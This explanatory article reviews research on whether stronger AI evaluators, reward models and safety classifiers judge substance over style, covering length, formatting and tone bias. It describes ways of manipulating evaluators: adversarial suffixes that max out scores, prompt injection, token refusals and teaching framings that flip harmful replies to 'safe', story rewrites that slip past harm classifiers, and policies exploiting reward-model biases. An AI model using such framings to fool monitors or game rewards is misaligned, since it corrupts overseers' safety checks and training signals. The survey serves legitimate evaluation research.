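# Will far more capable AI evaluators judge substance over style?

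## What is an AI evaluator, and what does it mean to judge style instead of substance?

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores other AI systems' answers or picks the better of two. Developers use evaluators to rank chatbots, to screen answers for harmful content, and to train new models on the evaluator's scores instead of human grades. They do so mostly because human grading is slow and expensive. But an evaluator's verdict can change when someone rewrites an answer in another tone or makes it longer without changing what it claims. Researchers disagree about whether this weakness will vanish as evaluators become far more capable. The question matters because training uses an evaluator's scores as a stand-in for what people value.

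### Two kinds of evaluator

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions, a question and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the practice and described three forms. In pairwise comparison, the model picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, and in reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution to check against. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other.

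A reward model is trained only to score answers. Developers take a language model, change it to output a single number instead of text, and train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Training on such judgements is called preference training. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes the usual method, which uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the formula puts the probability that A wins at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give even odds, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices, which don't include the reasons an answer won.

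The two kinds now overlap. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) covers generative reward models, which write a critique before they give a score. A reasoning evaluator likewise writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Typed decision models, at the other extreme, are mostly language models that developers have fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed answer and no text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested them as judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

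### How scores train a model

The model in training is called the policy. A developer gives it a question and samples several answers, and the evaluator scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new questions. Suppose three answers score 7.1, 6.8 and 4.0. The update favours whatever distinguishes the 7.1 answer from the others, so if its 0.3 lead over the second comes from tidy bullet points, the policy learns to produce them.

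*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the standard objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the answers of the model being trained have drifted from those of the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. This penalty slows every change and does not distinguish a drift towards better content from a drift towards better presentation.

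The survey concerns systems in which the evaluator uses a rubric, a list of written criteria such as correctness, completeness, clarity and safety. The evaluator scores a response on each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. Developers who include clarity are asking the evaluator to judge the writing, which suggests that attention to style is not always a mistake.

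Researchers call judgements AI feedback when they come from a model instead of a person. In *Constitutional AI*, an early and influential example, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They first had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers using a written principle and revise them, and they fine-tuned the model on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then produced two answers to each of many harmful prompts, and a model answered a multiple-choice question about which one better fitted a principle. The team combined these choices with human judgements of helpfulness, trained a reward model on them, and used its scores to train the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning. Human guidance on harm consisted of only roughly ten principles and a few examples.

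Bai and colleagues also reported that models identified harms better as their capabilities improved, which is early evidence for optimism about stronger evaluators. But they said the broader hope of AI supervising AI depends on the supervisor's capability keeping pace with that of the model it supervises, and on the supervisor staying aligned with human goals.

The method has since changed a good deal, but it is still used. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. People still take part too, and the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists preference selection among the tasks of Anthropic's crowd workers.

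### Measuring sensitivity to style

A style cue is a feature of how an answer is written, such as its length, formatting, tone or confidence, that can change while the content stays the same. Substance is what the answer asserts, whether that is true and complete, and whether the reasoning holds. Style sensitivity is how much a verdict changes when only a style cue changes.

The common measure is the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after an answer is restyled. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a strict version in *Style Over Substance*. They add fixed text before or after an answer without changing the answer itself, and they count only verdicts that were correct beforehand, so every flip is a new error. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares an evaluator's new verdict with its earlier one, whether or not the earlier one was correct, so its flip rate measures stability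 but not correctness.

Some flips have nothing to do with style. An evaluator given exactly the same input twice may return different verdicts, even with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, at zero. The rate of these flips is the noise floor. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four evaluators ten times on each item and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the evaluator. If 5% of verdicts flipped after a restyling, that would be strong evidence that style affects the steadiest of these evaluators, but noise alone could explain it in the least steady.

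However, consistency doesn't prove that an evaluator is good. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes the extreme case of an evaluator that always picks whichever answer comes first. Its judgments would be perfectly repeatable but as biased as possible.

Suppose an evaluator has given 200 correct verdicts. An experimenter rewrites the losing answers in a more confident tone without changing their claims, then asks the evaluator to judge again. If 12 verdicts flip, the flip rate is 6%. With a noise floor of 1%, about 2 verdicts would have flipped if the experimenter had sent the original answers again. The other five percentage points, or about 10 verdicts, are the estimated effect of the tone.

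Lukassen and colleagues call this difference the excess and show that it understates the cue's effect, because chance sometimes reverses a verdict that the cue has already reversed, which hides the flip. If chance and cue act independently, the true effect is the excess divided by (1 − 2 × noise floor), here 0.05 / 0.98, or 5.1%.

Luck is a poor explanation for the 12 flips. With a noise floor of 1%, 12 or more flips would occur by chance in about one in a million such experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the 95% interval around the flip rate runs from roughly 3.5% to 10% with 200 cases. The lower end is still above the noise floor, which is the condition Zhou and colleagues set for counting an effect as real. The experimenter may conclude that this change of tone alters this evaluator's verdict on a few per cent of questions like these.

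The evaluator may not have judged the other 188 cases on substance alone, because a score can move without changing the verdict. Under four of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tried, the typical typed decision model kept its verdict on 19 to 24% of prompts while its probability moved by more than 0.10. Someone who only wants to know which answer won can ignore such shifts, but in training the score itself is the reward, so every shift changes the reward.

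Changing an answer's style may also raise the noise floor. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave inconsistent verdicts on 0.5% of untouched answers and on 10% of the same answers inside one wrapper. When they asked three times and took the majority verdict, the flip rate for that wrapper fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%, so most of the effect was systematic.

### Three failures that often go by one name

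Complaints that evaluators "fall for style" mix up three problems with different causes.

The mildest form of judging style instead of substance is preferring one style when two answers have equal merit. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. As evaluators, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer as better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Relying on such a verdict doesn't lead anyone to believe something false. In training, however, even a slight preference pushes the policy in the same direction at every update.

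Accepting a fluent wrong answer is worse, because the verdict is then wrong about the substance. Wu and Aji (2023) reported that language models used as evaluators rated fluent answers with factual errors above correct ones. Missing knowledge explains some of these cases, and *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) accordingly lists knowledge gaps separately from biases. In other cases, the model can solve the problem but a plain grading prompt fails to draw on that ability. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could mark a wrong answer to an elementary maths problem as correct even though it solved the same problem when asked directly. In a test on ten maths questions, with the two answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced that to 6, and supplying a reference solution reduced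 it to 3.

Manipulation differs from both because a person or an optimisation process has produced the text to change the verdict. Li and colleagues describe work by Raina and others, who searched for short phrases that, when added to the end of a text, push an evaluator's score to the maximum regardless of the text's quality. Phrases found with a small model also worked on larger ones. Susceptibility varies widely between evaluators. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, one sentence of reassuring context flipped 12.3% of the correct "unsafe" verdicts of Llama Guard 4, a model built to screen for harmful content. No added text shifted the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another screening model, by more than 1.2%, which is below its noise floor of 1.5%.

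Manipulative text can also contain more than style. Zhou and colleagues separated additions that changed only the tone from additions that made a new claim, for instance about the purpose of the text. Changes in tone alone flipped about 2% of correct verdicts on the two most vulnerable evaluators, while added claims flipped 5 to 6%. A large reported effect of "style" may therefore come in good part from what a careful reader would call content.

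Greater capability would plausibly help most with detecting errors in well-written answers, since an evaluator that can identify the right answer has less need to rely on the prose. It would less obviously remove a preference for long answers. Resistance to manipulation depends on the manipulator's skill as well as on the evaluator.

### When style is evidence

A good evaluator considers how an answer is written as well as what it says. Li and colleagues include fluency, coherence and conciseness among the ordinary criteria of evaluation, and call clarity and readability essential in tasks such as translation and summarisation. If two answers give the same correct dose of a medicine but one doesn't state it until the fifth paragraph, the other serves the patient better. Tone can also carry information. If an author hedges only when unsure, readers can learn from the hedges which claims are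 uncertain.

This makes the experiments harder to interpret. Lukassen and colleagues report that rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. But both answers in each pair were supposed to be correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry or fearful rewrite can make an answer less clear and coherent, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable. Finding out how many would require rewrites that keep clarity fixed. Citations raise the same difficulty. Most of the evaluators were less likely to choose an answer with an added citation, but the researchers had invented the citations and some were implausible, so distrust may have been the right response.

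An evaluator's sensitivity to style is a fault only when the stylistic feature doesn't help the reader, or when it outweighs a difference in substance that should decide the judgment. Style can also be indirect evidence of substance, because people who write carefully have often thought carefully. This evidence is weaker when the author is a language model, which can write a wrong answer in polished prose as easily as a right one.

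### The question in dispute

Existing comparisons do not settle whether evaluators far more capable than today's will judge answers by their content and let the writing count only where it should. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) summarizes its results for stronger evaluators as "less biased, not unbiased." One position holds that a sufficiently able evaluator will see through presentation as an expert does. A second holds that evaluators learn a bias toward style from human data and preference training, and that a more capable learner may learn the bias better. A third holds that policies as capable as their evaluators will find and exploit any remaining sensitivity to style, however small it looks in tests. The last two are compatible, and the third could be right even if evaluators improve as much as proponents of the first expect.

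## Have larger, newer and reasoning evaluators become less swayed by style?

Evaluators have become less swayed by style in some respects. Newer and larger ones are much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and crude padding fools them less often than it fooled most models in 2023. Their preference for formatted text has not declined as much. Models that reason before they judge resist some cues better and others worse. The results also depend heavily on how bias is measured. Two 2026 studies tested the same Google model for length bias, and one found almost none while the other found a strong preference for longer answers.

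### The 2023 baseline

The usual starting point is the padding test by Zheng and colleagues, in which a repeated list swayed GPT-4 far less often than two weaker models. The evaluators always called a tie when they received two identical answers, so chance probably doesn't explain the weaker models' failures. The result is limited early evidence that more capable models are less swayed by padding, because the test had only 23 items. GPT-4 failed on two of them, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The test was also easy, since an evaluator that generally favours long answers can still pass by noticing that the list appears twice.

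A year later, the advantage of stronger models looked less reliable. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested six models for 12 kinds of bias. Claude 3.5 was generally the most resistant, but more advanced models did not always do better, and the best model depended on the bias. Evaluators were also easier to sway when the two answers were close in quality, which helps explain several later results.

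### Newer evaluators

In *Reliability without Validity*, the widest comparison across generations, Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 models released between April 2024 and March 2026. They measured the models' agreement with the reference verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses. Kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

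On JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B, the oldest model in the study, to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Kappa also rose across OpenAI's models, from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4.

The same three models had nearly identical kappas (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) on MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions and human preferences that Zheng and colleagues published. Over two years, OpenAI's models became far better at finding the correct answer, but their agreement with people about which answer was preferable hardly changed. This may be partly because people also disagree with each other about such answers.

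Norman and colleagues also checked whether longer answers won more often. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 models. They take this as a sign that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models, though they warn against assuming the same under other instructions or tasks. But the oldest models they tested were already close to zero, with 0.008 for Mixtral and 0.003 for GPT-4o, so their own results don't show a decline. They infer it by comparison with work from around 2023 that measured the effect in other ways.

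The results for formatting are much less encouraging. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) presented answers to 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Each evaluator saw the pairs in both orders and could call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so an evaluator with no preference scores 0 and one that always picks markdown scores 1. The five models scored between 0.10 and 0.76.

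The table sets these scores beside two measures of length bias, one from each study. The release dates come from Norman and colleagues.

| Evaluator | Released | Preference for markdown (Soumik) | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (*Reliability without Validity*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
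| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two oldest models have the weakest preference for markdown. Five models from four companies are too few to show that the preference is growing, but they give no evidence that it fades with each generation.

A preference for markdown could be reasonable if the formatting helps readers. To check this, Soumik and one volunteer chose between two versions of 30 answers without knowing which side would hold the markdown. They picked the markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and GPT-4o 53%. The human sample is tiny, and the two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. But even allowing for the margin of error, the human rate is at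 most about 70%, well below the rates for Claude and the two Gemini models.

The preference also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on mathematical questions. Their scores fell to 0.25 and 0 on creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. Headings and lists probably help more in a worked solution than in a story, so the evaluators seem to apply a sensible rule far too rigidly.

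### Why the two length results differ

Gemini 2.5 Pro shows almost no length bias in one study (0.0025) and a strong bias in the other (+0.40), but the two numbers measure different things.

Soumik's figure comes from 50 pairs built to isolate length. A language model expanded each short answer with elaboration but no new facts, raising the average length from 64 words to 178. An unbiased evaluator should call these pairs a tie. A score of +0.40 means the longer answer won far more often than the shorter one, for instance 70% to 30%. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 0.25 either way, so the preference for longer answers is real for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama, while the small negative scores of GPT-4o and Claude are indistinguishable from zero.

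Norman and colleagues instead used 2,391 ordinary comparisons, in which the answers differ in quality as well as length. A plainly better answer wins whatever its length, so a preference for length can affect only the close cases. Measuring the effect across all the comparisons makes it look smaller than it is in those cases.

A rough calculation suggests that dilution explains only part of the difference. In Soumik's sample of 400 MT-Bench comparisons, the human verdict was a tie in 24%. Suppose an evaluator favoured the longer answer by 0.40 in those cases and length played no part in the others. The overall correlation would be about 0.24 × 0.40, or 0.10, which is much smaller than 0.40 but still far above 0.0025. The studies also differed in other ways. Close pairs in ordinary data seldom differ in length by a factor of almost three, and the evaluators were given different instructions.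 Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most models that have it, with Gemini 2.5 Pro limited to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words.

The near-zero correlations with length are a little suspicious, because longer answers are often more complete and an evaluator that values completeness should favour them somewhat. When Soumik cut thorough answers to about 40% of their length, all five models preferred the full version in at least 88% of cases. The correlation between length and the human verdicts on the same MT-Bench pairs would show how strong a correlation to expect.

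Soumik's measure has weaknesses too. Some readers would reasonably prefer a fuller explanation to a 64-word answer, and the human check covered only formatting. The results also depended heavily on the scoring. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was the shorter text. Before Soumik corrected for this, all five models appeared to prefer concise answers.

Length therefore seems to determine the outcome of few ordinary comparisons, but several evaluators still favour the longer answer when the two are otherwise similar. Such comparisons are common in training because the competing answers come from the same policy.

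### Larger evaluators

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, by Yang, Hou and Yang, compares four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Using one family of models removes some of the differences between companies and generations. On LLMBar, a test that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one, accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest model to 62% at 4 billion parameters and 68% at 32 billion. Only the first increase was statistically significant. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest model did no better than the smallest (77% against 78%).

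They also padded answers with a fixed, harmless string of text. The resulting length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax M2 models. Size may not explain the difference, since the two families come from different companies and differ in many other ways. The smallest Qwen3 model also did no better than chance on LLMBar, so part of its sensitivity to padding may reflect an inability to do the task. If so, we can infer little from the improvement about what happens as good evaluators become excellent.

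Across the four MiniMax releases, all versions of an already capable model, reversing the order of the two answers changed between 11.7% and 14.7% of verdicts. The latest release, M2.7, had the highest rate. Answer order is as irrelevant to quality as style cues are, though it is not itself a style cue.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, found that larger evaluators can be more swayed by style than smaller ones. They collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution per problem. They then altered the programs without affecting their behaviour and asked evaluators whether each program was correct.

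Adding comments that misdescribed the task shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on average and that of the smaller GPT-4o-mini by 16.1. The larger Llama 3.1 model was also affected more, with a shift of 19.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version and 11.7 for the 8-billion one. But a comment reading "correct code" affected the smaller Llama model more, shifting its accuracy by 28.7 points, compared with 24.7 for the larger one.

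A larger model may make fuller use of its input, including a plausible falsehood, while being swayed less by a bare assertion. Some of the smaller models may also have had less accuracy to lose. But both kinds of comment make claims, so they test how easily claims mislead a model more than how much style sways it.

Two of the other changes come closer to pure style. Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with random strings of 24 letters, which people tend to find harder to read. Accuracy changed by 4.3 points on average, and in 80% of the conditions the evaluators became more likely to call the program correct. In a further test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, they added functions that the program never uses. With eight such functions, the model accepted 53% of the incorrect Python programs, up from 37%, apparently because it treated length as a sign of quality. All the models in this study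 date from early 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may be out of date, but the lack of any simple relationship with model size is hard to dismiss.

### Evaluators that reason before they judge

Reasoning is the easiest form of capability to isolate, because some models let the user switch it on and off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both ways, using questions with verifiable answers and having another model make the wrong answer wordier. The evaluator kept its original verdict in 73.9% of cases without reasoning and 83.5% with it, so changed verdicts fell by more than a third. Some of the remaining changes may be noise, since the model ran at temperatures at which repeated runs can differ.

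Reasoning also raised the evaluator's accuracy on the hardest category of chat questions from 60% to 79%, so its extra resistance to wordiness may come from being better at finding the right answer.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, reached a less favourable result. They compared four pairs of related models, with one model in each pair trained to reason. The reasoning models were generally more accurate, and in three of the four pairs they were also better on average at resisting prompt injection, which uses instructions hidden in an answer to manipulate the evaluator. All four reasoning models did better than their counterparts on LLMBar but worse on BiasBench, a test built around superficially appealing wrong choices.

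| Pair (without reasoning / with reasoning) | BiasBench score | LLMBar score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 81.3 → 65.0 | 76.5 → 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 82.5 → 67.5 | 67.7 → 79.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct / Thinking | 81.3 → 77.5 | 59.3 → 83.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct / Thinking | 80.0 → 75.0 | 64.6 → 77.6 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how reasoning models grade. These models tend to work through a list of criteria, and they give a long answer full of specific detail points on many of them. In LLMBar, the worse answer clearly departs from the user's request, and a systematic check catches that.

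The explanation is plausible, but BiasBench is a weak test. According to *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), it contains only 80 examples, and some of them test knowledge instead of bias. One example depends on an unusual use of "ice", as in breaking the ice, and an evaluator could fail it by misunderstanding the phrase. The gaps for the two Qwen3 pairs are only three and four questions, while those for the older pairs are 13 and 12, which are harder to attribute to luck.

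Zhou, Huang and colleagues built a larger benchmark to avoid these problems. It covers 12 kinds of bias, starts from 500 human-labelled comparisons for each, and counts only cases that the evaluator judged correctly before the change. They still found significant biases across 18 evaluators, including prompted judges and reward models.

Huang and colleagues also easily reduced the weakness they found by having the evaluator write a plan before judging, which separated primary criteria from secondary ones. The best version raised DeepSeek-R1's BiasBench score from 65.0 to 97.5 and QwQ-32B's from 67.5 to 95.0. Since the models did not change, they must already have been able to make most of these judgements correctly. But the best version combined the model's own plan with guidance the researchers had written for each type of problem. With only its own plan, DeepSeek-R1 reached 81.3, and Qwen2.5-32B,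 a non-reasoning model, got worse.

Soumik's results suggest why reasoning might help with length in one study and hurt in another. Asking the evaluators to analyse the answers step by step reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But it raised the preference for longer answers in four of the five models, including GPT-4o, where it rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Neither answer in those pairs was wrong, so the evaluators had no error to find and could easily credit the longer answer with being more thorough. Jayarao and colleagues had lengthened wrong answers, so their evaluators could find the mistake by reasoning.

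*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) offers further evidence that resistance depends on knowing the answer. The researchers attached false endorsements by authorities to wrong answers. On mathematical questions, this lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only from 94% to 91%, while DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning, fell from 60% to 33%. On history questions, where the two started out about equally accurate, R1 fell from 69% to 52% and V3 from 67% to 49%, almost the same amount. Reasoning protected the evaluator much more in mathematics, where it also helped find the answer.

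Wang and colleagues also told evaluators, falsely, that most people favoured the worse answer. They conclude that reasoning models are no more robust to this claim on questions of preference, though their figures are somewhat more favourable to reasoning. Averaged over four sets of human preferences, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 20.5 points of accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 32.5. But GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, lost only about 7, so differences between model families can outweigh the benefit of reasoning.

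In this study, inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers made reasoning models more likely to choose the second, even though the phrase contains no information about either answer. The phrase resembles the way these models correct themselves while reasoning, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training has taught them to give weight to such text. If that is right, a new ability can make models susceptible to a new style cue, which tests designed for older models would miss.

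### What the written reasoning leaves out

Evaluators that write out their reasoning may not reveal their biases, because an explanation can omit the cue that decided the verdict. Zheng and colleagues give an early example in which the order of two answers decided GPT-4's verdict. GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's answer when it came first, explaining that it was more detailed, but preferred the other answer when the two were swapped.

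Wang and colleagues found something similar in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it. Under the false claim about majority opinion, the reasoning typically began with an assessment on the merits, then noted the conflict with the supposed majority and adjusted its criteria until they favoured the majority's choice. The final justification read like an independent judgement and did not reveal the pressure that had changed the criteria.

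Sometimes an evaluator's reasoning does mention the cue. In one chemistry example, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reached the right answer and then explicitly followed a false citation instead. These are interpretations of particular examples and don't establish how often evaluators leave out the deciding cue, but they do show that a sensible explanation doesn't guarantee an unbiased verdict. The influence of length and formatting is especially easy to overlook, because an evaluator can describe a long answer as "thorough" or a formatted one as "clear", and sometimes the description is true. The reliable way to test for a cue's influence is to change the cue and see whether the verdict changes.

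The reasoning in the answers themselves can also affect the verdict. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs’ Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi showed evaluators the chain of reasoning behind an answer along with the answer. This changed verdicts substantially on factual and mathematical questions, and weaker and stronger evaluators responded differently. Some of these changes may be improvements, because a chain of reasoning is partly evidence and partly presentation.

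### Which cues shrink and which persist

More capable evaluators are much less swayed by obvious padding, or by wordiness in a wrong answer they can recognise as wrong, because their ability gives them a better basis for a verdict. They improve less, or not at all, when the answers are equally good or when they cannot work out which is right. Formatting is the clearest example of a cue that still sways them, and some models still prefer longer answers. Imitated reasoning may sway reasoning models more than others.

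The studies disagree most about length. Part of the disagreement arises because reasoning helps when the longer answer is wrong but can hurt when both answers are acceptable. The rest arises because the studies use measures that can't be converted into one another, and because model families differ for unknown reasons. GPT-4o, the oldest of Soumik's five evaluators, was the closest to human readers on formatting, which would be surprising if newer models were simply better judges.

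These results mostly concern judgments of helpfulness and correctness, and judgments of ethics and harm may follow a different pattern. The researchers also chose which cues to test, whereas a policy in training can find cues that nobody thought to test. To measure the trend better, researchers could test several generations of one company's models on the same controlled pairs, with reasoning on and off, and have many people judge those pairs too.

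## Does the same trend hold when evaluators judge ethics and harm?

No clear trend has emerged. Larger models agree with people somewhat more often on moral and safety questions, but no study shows that the influence of tone or framing steadily falls as models get larger. Putting reassuring text before a harmful answer barely affects some evaluators' verdicts, but it led one evaluator to change a fifth of its correct verdicts. The grading instructions can matter more than the choice of model, and verdicts on everyday moral disputes depend heavily on how the question is asked.

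### Judging without an answer key

Knowing the right answer helps protect an evaluator from being swayed, but thoughtful people disagree about the right answer to many ethical questions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the moral judgements of people and language models. The models matched people in cases where most people agreed, but missed the range of views where people were divided. An evaluator that disagrees with someone about a case that divides people hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

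AI evaluators can also disagree about safety. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same answers with no reference verdict. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. For safety, alpha was 0.60 on English answers to requests about violence, crime or self-harm, but −0.04 on those about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, even though raw agreement in the latter category was 74%.

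Part of that disagreement was about standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the second group of answers unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other five evaluators did not apply that standard. Greater capability wouldn't by itself settle which standard is right.

The lack of an answer key also makes evaluators hard to test. Using one model to check another's moral perception assumes that the checker already has that ability. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) call this a bootstrapping problem in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Researchers usually test for consistency instead, which can expose a fault when nobody knows the right verdict but doesn't prove good judgement. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues restyled the advice, GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts agreed 99% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.13 because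 it gave nearly every answer the same label.

Tone is a particular problem when evaluators judge ethics and harm because it is usually informative. Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so in ordinary data an apology is good evidence that an answer is safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) point out in *Safer or Luckier?* that an evaluator could agree with human labels just by detecting apologies. Such an evaluator would do well on ordinary accuracy tests. The shortcut fails only when an apology accompanies harmful content, and test designers have to create such cases deliberately.

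### How framing changes safety verdicts

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 models as evaluators on 2,303 pairs of answers. In their first test, they paired each answer with a copy that began with an apologetic refusal but was otherwise identical, so the right verdict was a tie. They scored each evaluator by how much more often it chose the apologetic copy than the original. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 out of a possible 100. Only Command R Plus, from the AI company Cohere, scored close to zero.

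A more realistic test used ordinary comparisons between two models, with the apology added to all of one model's answers. That model's win rate shifted by up to 15 points. As with length, the apology had less influence when the answers really differed, but a 15-point shift could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models.

Making the answers wordier had little effect, changing win rates by less than 2.5 points for every evaluator. Adding invented sources either made no difference or counted against an answer. The cues that sway an evaluator evidently depend on what it is judging, so results on helpfulness may not carry over to safety.

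Turning an answer into a story can also hide harm. For *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as stories, news reports or bulleted lists. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels reached almost the same verdicts. But three of the four screening models missed more of the 50 harmful answers in story form. HarmBench's classifier missed 18 instead of 6, ShieldGemma 35 instead of 25, and WildGuard 6 instead of 1. Llama Guard 3 missed 1 instead of 2, but flagged 9 harmless answers instead of 6. Bulleted lists, which many evaluators of helpfulness favour, changed each model's number of correct verdicts by only one or two.

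WildGuard was the most accurate of the four evaluators on the original answers, but it missed all 50 harmful ones when the researchers put harmless text before and after them. High accuracy on ordinary examples is therefore a poor guide to how well an evaluator will judge answers presented in unusual ways.

The September 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues has the tightest controls, because the replies themselves never changed. It used 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. Six framings could make a harmful reply sound safe, and three could make a refusal sound dangerous. The eight evaluators were GPT-4o-mini with two rubrics, three other general models, two screening models and a simple keyword filter.

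The table gives the percentage of correct "unsafe" verdicts that flipped under the two most effective framings. One put a token refusal before the harmful content, and the other presented the content as teaching material.

| Evaluator | Token refusal | Teaching context | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 19.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
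| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The token refusal flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 0.4% of Claude's on the same replies. The teaching context affected Llama Guard 4 most and barely affected GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek's flips may all be noise, since both rates are below its noise floor.

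Both of these framings add a claim about the reply. Changes in tone alone, when pooled, flipped at most 2.1% of correct verdicts on the two most vulnerable evaluators and at most 0.6% on the other language models. The most effective tone change, a passage of ethical reflection, flipped 4.8% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues call the individual tone effects only suggestive, because none showed a significant shift towards leniency after they corrected for the number of tests.

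Cautious language sometimes had the opposite effect. When harmful replies began with a disclaimer, Claude caught ten that it had missed in their original form, and it still caught every one that it had caught before.

The token refusal's effect also varied by subject. It flipped 46% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 verdicts on malware and hacking. This may be because harmful code is easier to recognise whatever surrounds it, while a reassuring sentence blends in with harmful prose. However, there were few verdicts on each subject.

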